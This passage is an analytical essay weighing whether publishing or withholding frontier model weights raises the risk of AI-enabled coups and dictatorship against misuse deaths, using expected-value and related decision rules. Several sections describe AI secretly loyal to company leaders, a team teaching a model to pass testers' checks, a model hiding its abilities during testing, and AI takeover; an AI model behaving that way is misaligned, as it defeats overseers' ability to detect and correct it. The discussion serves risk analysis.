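Estimates of how far withholding a model concentrates power rest on judgement at nearly every step, because researchers can't run trials of a coup as they can of whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Analysts can still break the question into a chain of steps like the one for misuse and ask which steps a release would change.

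### The chain

Suppose the people who hold a model keep a lead over everyone else that is large enough to matter for T years. Let n be the number of people who could each turn the model to their own ends, c the chance that any one of them tries to seize power in a given year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L the chance that the new regime lasts. If these chances are small, then

chance of a lasting seizure of power = n × c × T × *s* × L.

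If 10 people each have a 0.5% chance per year of trying to seize power, the chance of an attempt during a two-year lead is about 10%. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a successful seizure has a 20% chance of lasting, the chance of a lasting seizure of power is about 1 in 1,000.

A developer deciding whether to publish the model needs to know how much of that 1 in 1,000 chance publication would remove. If publishing shortens the lead to 18 months and changes nothing else, the chance falls to 0.75 in 1,000, so withholding adds 1 in 4,000. If the lead comes mostly from the company's chips and staff, publishing one model might shorten it by only a week, and withholding would then add about 1 in 100,000. Attributing the full 1 in 1,000 to withholding would overstate its effect fourfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

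The risk may not rise in proportion to the length of the lead. Suppose a plot takes a year to carry out and works only while the lead lasts. With a 24-month lead, a plotter can start at any time in the first 12 months. With an 18-month lead, the plotter must start in the first six, so shortening the lead by a quarter halves the risk. Shortening it from 11 months to five doesn't reduce the risk, because both are too short for the plot. Nobody knows how long such a plot would take with very capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that the holder of a short lead could make its dominance permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

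Counting the people who control a model can also give a misleading estimate of the risk, because the risk depends on how many of them must act together. If each of 10 executives has an independent 5% chance of being willing to stage a coup, and any of them could do it alone, there is a 40% chance that at least one is willing. If the plot needs two particular executives, the chance that both are willing is 0.25%. Requiring two people to approve every change to a model could therefore reduce the risk more than releasing the model would.

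### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a very small group take over a state, even an established democracy. All three depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that never refuse. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Releasing the model more widely does little to prevent this, because a citizen with a copy still cannot countermand an order to the army's robots. The paper instead recommends that armies buy AI from several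 suppliers and that no one person direct enough military systems to stage a coup.

A company's leaders could build AI that appears to serve everyone but is secretly loyal to them, and that passes this loyalty on to the systems it helps build. Some of those systems might eventually run weapons. A hidden loyalty is hardest to detect when the developer is far ahead of its overseers, so giving outsiders strong models could help them find it.

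But release can also help people planning a coup. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson agrees that they would want to spread their AI faster than their rivals spread theirs, since the coup might well fail if another company's systems controlled half the army. If a model has an undetected secret loyalty, keeping it inside the company may be safer than letting the whole government adopt it.

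**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons, break into military systems or plan a political takeover. They might not need a whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Wider release affects this route most directly, but even here the paper recommends sharing capabilities with several independent groups, which is closer to giving selected users access than to releasing open weights.

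In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a company could carry out such a plot, because it would take a conspiracy between the chief executive, several of the people who test the model's goals and the security staff who should notice unauthorised changes. He compares it to a hospital chief getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Davidson thinks the conspiracy could be smaller, because the team that shapes a model's character could teach the model to pass the testers' checks if the team had access to their code. A chief executive who had replaced those teams with obedient AI would need even fewer accomplices. Alexander's objection is strong while people do this work, but it weakens as companies automate it.

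Davidson also points to a technical obstacle. An army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, so a secretly loyal general model would have to help design them all to leave the plotters in control. Military contractors would review those designs, partly because they already worry about Chinese spies.

A release can also strengthen governments that are already powerful. Davidson considers fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, to be at very large risk because their leaders start with most of the power they would need. Refusing to sell to such governments might gain time, but Davidson expects China to eventually build its own powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies.

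### Published estimates

80,000 Hours estimated a roughly 0.3% chance that a totalitarian regime will entrench itself indefinitely within about the next century. It multiplied three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes this possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. 80,000 Hours presents this as a rough calculation that readers can redo with their own numbers.

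The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input | Original estimate | Overall risk if the input is 10% | Overall risk if it is 50% | Overall risk if it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology makes entrenchment possible | 25% | 0.13% | 0.63% | 1.25% |
| Someone tries | 25% | 0.13% | 0.63% | 1.25% |
| The attempt succeeds | 5% | 0.63% | 3.1% | 6.25% |

Raising either the chance that the technology will exist or the chance that someone will try to use it to 100% would only quadruple the overall risk, while raising the chance of success to 100% would multiply it by twenty. A release would also be most likely to change the chance of success, because that depends on how far ahead of its rivals the regime is. If each of the three inputs could be half or double the original guess, the overall risk could be anywhere from 0.04% to 2.5%.

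The inputs also affect one another. Forethought's paper on coups suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so a longer lead could make an attempt both more likely and more likely to succeed. If withholding models raised each of those two probabilities by a fifth, the overall risk would rise by 44%, from 0.31% to 0.45%.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5% per century, close to 80,000 Hours' figure. The agreement means little, because both estimates are largely guesswork and only Caplan's requires a world government.

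Caplan's conditional estimates are more informative. The risk falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the risk at 3% if parents are free to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. His estimate therefore varies 250-fold with the number of countries and about threefold with who controls a powerful technology. Caplan also worries that fear of catastrophes such as pandemics could lead governments to adopt widespread surveillance, which a totalitarian movement could then take over. If he is right, some measures against misuse would themselves concentrate power.

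More recent estimates are higher but concern less extreme events. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would lead in AI and that their chief executives would want more power. He was less sure that one of them would do something truly egregious, or that the plot would then work, and gave each step a chance of roughly 40%. Multiplying these gives 16%, which his other conditions reduce to about 10%. He also wondered whether the estimate should be higher, since either a company or a president could stage the coup. The estimate covers the next 30 years, according to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with him on The Cognitive Revolution.

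Davidson's 10% for an American coup and 80,000 Hours' 0.3% for a permanent regime are compatible, because a coup might not spread beyond one country, or the regime might fall within a few decades. Even if every permanent regime began with such a coup, the two estimates would agree if about 3% of those coups led to one.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts in late 2025 on the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They estimated 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation, falling to 12% and 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The two dangers look almost equally likely, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

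But the survey's "catastrophic" category covers events as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and authoritarian lock-in, and the researchers acknowledge that lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths. An expert who expected AI companies to take $100 billion from everyone else could give power centralisation a high figure without expecting a coup. The survey therefore doesn't show that the two harms are equally large or that a dictatorship is nearly as likely as a major attack.

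Alexander estimates a 30% chance that something permanently curtails humanity's potential, assuming AI does not wipe humanity out. That figure covers engineered plagues, nuclear war, partly misaligned AI and abhorrent regimes. Because it combines misuse with concentrated power, readers can't use it to weigh one against the other.

None of these estimates gives the effect of releasing a single model, and deriving it from Davidson's 10% takes at least three more guesses. Suppose exclusive access accounts for a third of the risk, this model covers a tenth of the period in which such access could be decisive, and publishing it would halve the lead during that time. Publication would then lower the risk of a coup by about 0.17 percentage points, or 1 in 600. If it shortened the lead by only a twentieth, the reduction would be 1 in 6,000.

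### Models that stay inside companies

The best public evidence about the size of the lead concerns an unreleased Anthropic model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on August 14 that it had a model, Model 2, more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them.

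The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capabilities index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may mean little. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates the gap because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it every general skill.

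A one-month lead is unlikely to help anyone seize a country. It matters more if staff use the better model to build the next one, because the lead may then grow. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, so the company may not know exactly how large the lead is.

Outsiders know even less. The August report covered events up to July 15, so Model 2 had existed for at least a month when the public learned of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so. The lead over outsiders also varies. An organisation with access to Mythos 5 lacked only Model 2, while an ordinary customer also lacked Mythos 5's freedom from certain safeguards.

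By November, the gap appeared much larger. Mills reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to reserve all future frontier models for internal use. Their main worry was that they could not control the models. By then, an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results.

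An internal-only policy would turn a lead of months into one that lasts until a rival catches up. Some people see a middle course, in which companies keep the most capable models internal and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get a proof or a drug candidate without being able to direct the model that produced it. That would spread many of the economic benefits but leave the companies to choose which problems the models work on.

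Other insiders want to stop training new models. If every leading company did so, neither attackers nor executives would gain the new capabilities, but if only one did, its rivals would take the lead. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

### Whether open weights spread power when computing is scarce

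Publishing the weights gives everyone the same model, but not the same number of chips to run it on. In its paper on coups, Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each needed about as much computation as a human brain. Since the copies would work around the clock, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. A rival with the same weights but a thousandth of the computing power would have the equivalent of only 5 to 50 million workers.

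A simple model shows when the weights still matter. Suppose a company owns a share k of the world's AI computing, and its model does q times as much useful work per chip as the next best. Its share of all AI work is

kq ÷ (kq + 1 − k).

If the company owns 30% of the computing power and its model is twice as productive as the ones others use, it does 46% of all AI work. Publishing the weights makes everyone's chips equally productive, so its share falls to 30%. If it owns 80% of the computing power, its share falls only from 89% to 80%. Publishing the weights therefore spreads power most when others already own many of the chips.

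Those other people may not be ordinary citizens. If three cloud companies own the remaining 70% in the first example, they get most of the power that the developer gives up, leaving four strong companies instead of one dominant one. That might prevent a coup by the developer, but it would do little for a user whom all four refuse to serve.

The objection is weaker for uses that need only one or a few copies of a model. A newspaper can search a government's contracts for signs of corruption, and an independent expert can test a company's claims about its product. Winning an arms race or running a national propaganda campaign takes far more copies. Open weights may therefore help people expose an abuse of power without giving them the means to resist if the abuse continues.

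Hosted access avoids the shortage of chips, because the provider supplies the computing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests requiring the leading company to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other AI developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Both measures would limit the company's lead without releasing the weights publicly, where criminals could use them, but a government would have to enforce them against a very powerful company.

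### One Western project or several

The same work examines a more extreme case, in which Western countries merge all their AGI efforts into one project. It identifies three ways this would concentrate power.

- No competitor would remain with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would have more resources than any one company had before.
- The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, because companies offer better products to more people at lower prices mainly to keep up with rivals.
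- The project would work more closely with the American government. A president has limited time, and can supervise one project much more closely than five.

Competition among American AI companies also limits American power abroad. In the AXRP interview, Davidson argues that these companies will bid down the price of the AI they sell to other countries, whereas a dictator could force them all to charge as much as foreigners could bear. The same argument counts against keeping the best models internal, because if no company releases its best models, there is no competition to lower their price.

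Merging Western AI projects into one would end the race between the companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. A single project could also have better security, so that fewer dangerous actors would steal the weights. These benefits are uncertain, because China might speed up in response and try harder to steal the model, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect.

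Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is a tentative best guess. The conclusion could change if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain several competing projects, or if someone found a reliable way to check a single project's power. It could also change if the expected harm from the spread of world-ending technologies, or from AI escaping human control, outweighed the harm from concentrated power. Forethought doubts that it does, but says it has not modelled this comparison, which a release decision needs.

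The design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. Davidson thinks a carefully planned central project could carry less risk of a coup than today's companies, which face few constraints, though he would prefer several regulated projects to either. Withholding one model concentrates power far less than a merger would, because the company's competitors stay in business. If all the leading companies kept their best models internal, the public would lose access much as it would under a single project, but the companies could still watch one another.

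### What researchers can measure

Nobody can observe the chance of a coup directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures. Each measure covers only some of the steps between withholding a model and a coup.

| Measure | What it helps to estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of AI computing | How many copies each holder can run | Who could commandeer the machines in a crisis |
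| Lag between internal use and outside access | How long the lead lasts | How large the lead is, and models that companies never disclose |
| Number of independent holders | How many others could expose or resist a plot | Collusion, and a government that can command all of them |
| Frequency of past coups | How often people try and succeed | AI that replaces the human supporters a coup used to need |
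| Number of staff needed to alter a model secretly | How large a conspiracy would have to be | AI that takes over those people's jobs |

A short lag is reassuring only if progress is slow. If AI improves three times as fast as before, a two-month lag leaves outsiders as far behind as a six-month lag once did. The number of independent holders of a model also depends on the threat. Three rival companies can watch one another for secret loyalties, but if all three must obey the same president, they count as one holder when the threat is a coup by that president.

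The only observed frequencies come from past coups. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, but even a record with none cannot show that the risk is tiny. If researchers had observed 1,000 country-years without a coup, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% a year at 95% confidence, or about 9% over 30 years. That upper bound, which excludes any effect of AI, is close to Davidson's estimate.

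Companies could test the last measure themselves by asking a few trusted employees to try to insert a harmless hidden behaviour into a model, then recording how many people had to cooperate and whether anyone else noticed. If the number of people needed fell from ten to two as AI took over more of the work, that would be better evidence of growing risk than another survey of experts.

The five measures track what people can do but not whether anyone can stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because the outcome depends on whether those in charge are accountable and others can contest their decisions. Two countries could have the same share of computing and equally long lags, even if only one has courts that can make an AI company open its records. Researchers could track how often companies and governments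 comply when a court or regulator rules against them.

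## Expected value: multiplying chances by losses

Expected value is the usual rule for weighing risks that differ in both probability and size. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes the rule as multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and preferring the option with the higher total. When the outcomes are harms, the option with the smaller expected loss is better. The rule requires measuring both harms in the same unit, and the calculations here use lives.

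### The break-even reduction

Suppose a developer must either publish a model's weights or keep the model internal. Let M be the expected loss from misuse if it keeps the model internal, and *m* the extra misuse loss if it publishes. Let *p* be the chance of a permanent dictatorship if it keeps the model internal, D the loss if that happens, and *r* the fraction by which publishing lowers *p*. Then

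expected loss from withholding = M + *p* × D

expected loss from publishing = M + *m* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × D.

Publishing is better if *r* × *p* × D is greater than *m*. The break-even reduction, the smallest cut in the chance of dictatorship that would justify the extra misuse, is therefore

*r* = *m* ÷ (*p* × D).

If publishing adds 1,000 expected deaths and the expected loss from dictatorship is 100,000 lives, publishing has to lower the chance of dictatorship by at least 1% of its current level. If publishing adds more than 100,000 expected deaths, even eliminating the danger of dictatorship would not justify it. Other benefits of publishing, such as new medicines, reduce *m* and make the test easier to pass.

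### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025, Greenblatt applied this kind of reasoning to biological weapons in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies' models to reach the same level, and asked whether it would be bad if some of those companies published the weights.

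He starts with an estimate of about 100,000 expected deaths a year. He compares a world that has such open models with one in which nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards, so the figure measures the effect of allowing a whole class of releases. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

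A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year, not 100,000. To get 100,000 from pandemics of that size, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, which is higher than "somewhat more" suggests. A heavier tail could also account for the difference. If open models also added a 0.01% annual chance of an epidemic that killed 700 million people, that would supply the missing 70,000, and most of the expected deaths would come from an event a tenth as likely as the smaller pandemic. Greenblatt does say that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, and that early attacks might inspire imitators, as mass shootings do.

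Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for a pandemic's wider economic damage, so 100,000 deaths a year would be a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, because they would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same model in closed form. A commenter on his post compared the deaths with those from past epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At that rate, epidemics would kill 2.36 million people a year today, and another 100,000 deaths would raise the toll by about 4%.

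Greenblatt still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open models could reduce larger risks later. He is mainly concerned about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. Outside researchers can retrain an open model, examine its internal workings and use a version that never refuses, all of which could help them make later systems safer. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He brings up coups only here, as another large risk that greater awareness would help reduce.

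He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people. A year of open models would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered this total by one part in 16,000, so his conclusion depends more on the size of the later risk than on any evidence about the benefit. But he accepts that open models could also increase the later risk by helping outsiders develop more capable AI. Raising the total by the same fraction would double the harm from open models, and nobody can measure so small an effect in either direction.

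Greenblatt does not campaign for release, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. He also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against these releases, partly because open weights are popular and opposing them would hurt them politically.

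He names several developments that would change the balance. Open weights would probably be harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could spread and sustain themselves without human help. Their benefits would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He guesses that removing dangerous virology from the training data might cut the risk two- or threefold. Much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, but not once models can help design new weapons.

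### Objections to the estimate

The most damaging comment on Greenblatt's post was about how much open models benefit safety research. The commenter had looked for safety research that used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, a developer could publish only small models, which will become dangerous later than large ones, and safety research would still get most of the benefit. A reply pointed out that people did use a model with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to bigger ones.

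Readers also disagreed about the deaths. One thought 0.1% was too low but gave no reason. Another doubted that terrorists try to cause as much damage as they can. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for cheap and destructive plots, and many of the entries needed no biological weapon, yet terrorists have not carried them out. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential attackers reduces the risk substantially, but he doubted that anyone could be confident the number was low enough to rule out a few slightly competent attempts.

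Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed nobody. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack would then frighten governments into a ban before a large one became possible. But the median is a poor guide to expected deaths, because the rare worst attacks cause most of them. A ban would also leave existing copies in circulation. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

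Other comments raised risks that Greenblatt had left out. North Korea probably could not build a leading model from scratch but might be able to retrain a published one for weapons work. A model might hide its abilities during testing and spread out of control after its developer published it. One reader thought Covid-19 had made societies more reactive, and feared that a series of biological attacks would do the same just when governments had to make their most important decisions about AI. All three would increase the later risks that open models are supposed to reduce, so even small effects could cancel a benefit of one part in 16,000.

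One commenter dismissed the whole debate as self-serving because the companies that warn about open models sell closed ones. The commenter also recalled the American government's attempts to restrict encryption. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to check their figures, but it doesn't provide a better estimate of the deaths.

### Replacing takeover with dictatorship

The same 100,000 deaths a year can be compared with the expected loss from concentrated power. Suppose a permanent dictatorship is as bad as losing eight billion lives, about as many as there are people today. 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of one in roughly the next century is 0.31%, so the expected loss is about 25 million lives. Open models would offset one year of deaths if they lowered the chance of dictatorship by 0.4% of its current value (100,000 ÷ 25 million), and ten years of deaths if they lowered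 it by 4%. In absolute terms, these changes are very small, about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 8,000.

These figures are illustrative. The eight billion is a moral judgement, and no study has measured how much open weights reduce the chance of a dictatorship. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists "benefit-sharing and diffusion of power" as one of four kinds of benefit from open weights, but this listing doesn't show how large the benefit is.

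The previous section's invented figures for an American coup give some idea of how large the cut might be. Under those figures, publishing one model would lower the risk of a coup by 1.7% of its value if it halved the developer's lead, and by 0.17% if it shortened the lead by a twentieth. If the chance of a permanent dictatorship falls in the same proportion, the 1.7% cut would justify one year of the extra deaths but not ten, and the 0.17% cut would not justify even one year.

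However, that comparison counts the deaths from the whole class against a single model, when both sides of the calculation should apply to the same decision. If an equally capable open model would have appeared four months later anyway, publishing this one adds only about 33,000 deaths. The break-even reduction is then 0.13%, so a reduction of 0.17% is enough to reverse the result.

### Changing the inputs

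Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold change in any input changes the break-even reduction tenfold.

| Inputs | Break-even cut for one year of deaths | Break-even cut for ten years of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths a year, 0.31% chance of dictatorship, loss of 8 billion lives | 0.4% | 4% |
| One input ten times more favourable to release: 10,000 deaths, a 3.1% chance or 80 billion lives | 0.04% | 0.4% |
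| One input ten times less favourable: 1 million deaths, a 0.031% chance or 800 million lives | 4% | 40% |
| All three inputs ten times more favourable | 0.0004% | 0.004% |
| All three inputs ten times less favourable | 400%, so no cut is enough | 4,000%, so no cut is enough |

The last two rows differ by a factor of a million, but each applies only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten and the errors are unrelated, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 54 (10 to the power √3). That puts the cut for one year of deaths between 0.007% and 22%.

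Errors this large are realistic. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports that Stephen Clare's article for 80,000 Hours originally put the chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the present figure. At 1 in 30,000, the expected loss is 267,000 lives. Justifying one year of deaths would then require cutting the chance by 37.5%, and no cut could justify ten years of them. Althaus gives a considerably higher chance that such a regime will control a non-trivial part of humanity's future.

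Part of the hundredfold difference may come from what each figure covers. The calculation here covers any leader or group that entrenches its rule, and 80,000 Hours lists a regime doing so in one large country as a possible route. If that country had a billion people and the loss were a billion lives, the break-even cut for one year would be 3.2%.

Discounting can matter even more. The starting discount rate in Commey's comparison of release policies is 0.35 a year. At that rate, a constant loss that lasts forever counts for less than three years of the same loss undiscounted. This may suit a contest over hacking tools that will soon be obsolete, but not a comparison with permanent dictatorship.

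The range an analyst considers plausible for the inputs also affects the answer. Hosted or gated access was the best policy in 7.7% of the combinations when Commey varied the inputs over narrow ranges, and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide.

With inputs this poor, knowing where the ranking reverses is often more useful than knowing which option is better. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that open release becomes better than controlled access once well-resourced adversaries would find substitutes fast enough. The ranking does not always reverse, however. If small-time misuse is severe, controlled access is better at any speed, and if the benefits of access are very large, open release is. A developer can use the break-even reduction in the same way. It may not know whether publishing would cut the chance of dictatorship by 0.1% or 1%, but still be confident that publishing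 would not cut it by 40%.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

An improbable outcome can decide an expected-value comparison if the stakes are high enough. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that civilisation might one day support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would prevent all of them, and that Bostrom's estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Even if the chance of dictatorship were one in a trillion trillion, the expected loss would be 10²⁶ lives, far more than any pandemic could kill. The developer would have to publish or withhold the model according to which made dictatorship less likely, however small the difference.

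Philosophers call this pattern fanaticism. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can save one life for certain by paying for bed nets, or fund research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value however small the chance is, and Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive.

Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism, for example by ignoring very small probabilities, is worse than accepting it. Suppose someone can exchange a certain benefit for one that is slightly less likely but far larger, and can then repeat this kind of exchange many times. Each exchange looks attractive, but together they replace the certain benefit with a tiny chance of a vast one. Anyone who prefers the original benefit to the final gamble must either reject at least one exchange that looked attractive or accept inconsistent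 preferences.

Ignoring small probabilities also makes little difference in realistic cases. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that voters and governments usually face tiny changes in moderate probabilities rather than tiny probabilities, such as giving up a certain gain of 1 to raise the chance of gaining 1,000 from 49.9% to 50.1%. Anyone who thinks it fanatical to chase tiny probabilities will probably object to this trade too, although none of its outcomes is improbable.

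The release example has the same structure. The chance of dictatorship is about 1 in 320 whether or not the developer publishes, and the break-even cut is 1 in 80,000. A rule to ignore outcomes less likely than 1 in 10,000 would have no effect, because dictatorship is more likely than that either way. Under a rule to ignore changes smaller than 1 in 10,000, the developer would disregard each of 80 such releases, even if together they changed the chance by 1 in 1,000.

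Tarsney proves that a general requirement to reject fanatical trades conflicts with three modest principles, including that preferences should not be circular. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead leave some options unranked. For a release decision, it helps to check whether the result holds without the extreme outcome. The 0.4% figure depends on a loss of eight billion lives and a chance of about 1 in 320, which are uncertain but not astronomical. An argument for release that works only by counting 10⁵² lives could justify almost any number of deaths now.

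### Probabilities that are only ranges

The standard calculation needs an exact probability for every outcome, which *Exceeding Expectations* explicitly assumes. Nobody has evidence that favours 0.31% over 0.1% or 1%. One response is to use a range of probabilities and call an option better only if its expected loss is smaller at every point in the range.

Suppose the chance of dictatorship is between 0.03% and 3%, and publishing would cut that chance by between 1% and 5%. The expected benefit is then between 24,000 and 12 million lives. If publishing adds between 1,000 and 10,000 expected deaths, it is better than not publishing across the whole range. If it adds between 10,000 and 1 million, the better option depends on where the true values fall within these ranges.

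Ranges avoid false precision, but their ends are guesses too. In this example, if the lower end of the cut is zero rather than 1%, publishing is no longer better across the whole range, however few deaths it adds. A sceptic can nearly always say that the cut might be zero, so ranges wide enough to satisfy everyone will seldom show that publishing is better when it adds any risk. If publishing might also add no deaths, such ranges will seldom show that withholding is better either.

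A defender of expected value can reply that a decision has to be made anyway, and that averaging over the range is better than leaving the choice to habit or commercial pressure. But the average can be far from the middle estimate. If 0.03%, 0.3% and 3% are equally likely, the average chance is 1.11%, nearly four times the middle one, and the break-even cut for one year falls from 0.4% to 0.11%. If 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million deaths a year are also equally likely, the average number of deaths rises by the same factor and the cut returns to 0.4%. An analyst who allows for extreme values of one risk but uses a middle estimate for the other will therefore give the first more weight in the comparison.

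### Deaths now for a speculative gain

People may also object that choosing by expected value means sacrificing actual victims for a benefit nobody will ever confirm. Wilkinson accepts that the donor who funds the research will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. In the debate over open weights, Alexander admits that accepting anthrax deaths and billion-dollar hacks "sounds callous".

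In biology, though, the victims are far from certain. If Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths come from a 0.33% yearly chance of a pandemic the size of Covid-19, there is a 97% chance that ten years will pass without one. People who would live under a dictatorship are also potential victims, and they shouldn't be ignored just because nobody can name them. The objection is stronger for hacking, because publishing a model that is very good at it will almost certainly harm someone.

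The evidence for the benefit is still much weaker than the evidence for the deaths. An expected value calculation accounts for this by giving a doubtful argument a lower probability. Suppose a developer has an argument that publishing would cut the chance of dictatorship by 4%, but thinks the argument has only a 10% chance of being right. The expected cut is 0.4%, just enough to offset one year of deaths. If there is also a 6% chance that publishing would raise the chance of dictatorship by 4%, for instance by strengthening a police state, the expected cut falls to 0.16%, which is too small to offset those deaths.

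A speculative benefit therefore still counts, but for less. Discounting the benefit does not answer the complaint that the people who might die never agreed to the exchange. Greenblatt demands an impartial decision-maker partly in response to that complaint, and a better estimate would not remove the need for such a decision-maker.

### When one risk changes the other

The break-even formula counts a release's effects on misuse and dictatorship separately, so it leaves out the possibility that a successful attack could itself make a dictatorship more likely, for instance through the surveillance that Caplan fears governments would adopt. Alexander expects that even two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack would make the government "go into panic mode and ban everything".

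Suppose open models add a 3.3% chance of a major attack over ten years, and such an attack would make a permanent dictatorship 50% more likely. The added risk of attack would then raise the chance of dictatorship by about 1.7% in relative terms (3.3% × 50%). Offsetting ten years of deaths takes a net relative reduction of 4%, so open models would have to reduce the chance of dictatorship by 5.7% in other ways.

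Those who hold a model exclusively might also misuse it themselves. If publishing the model would prevent deaths from that misuse, those deaths reduce *m*.

Faster AI progress may also increase both risks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 5% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 1% if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States, would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, they expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

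Expected losses can be added whether or not the events are connected, so these links do not invalidate the rule, but they do make it risky to multiply one average by another. Suppose rapid and slow progress are equally likely, and the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 0.6% with rapid progress and 0.02% with slow progress. Suppose also that open models cut that chance by 0.7% of its value with rapid progress and have no effect with slow progress. Using the average chance (0.31%) and the average cut (0.35%) gives a benefit of about 87,000 lives, less than the 100,000 lost to one year of misuse. Calculating each case separately and then averaging gives 168,000 lives, because open models help most when the danger is greatest.

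## Maximin, precaution and regret: guarding against the worst case

Expected value depends on probabilities that are largely guesswork, but two other decision rules don't require any. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

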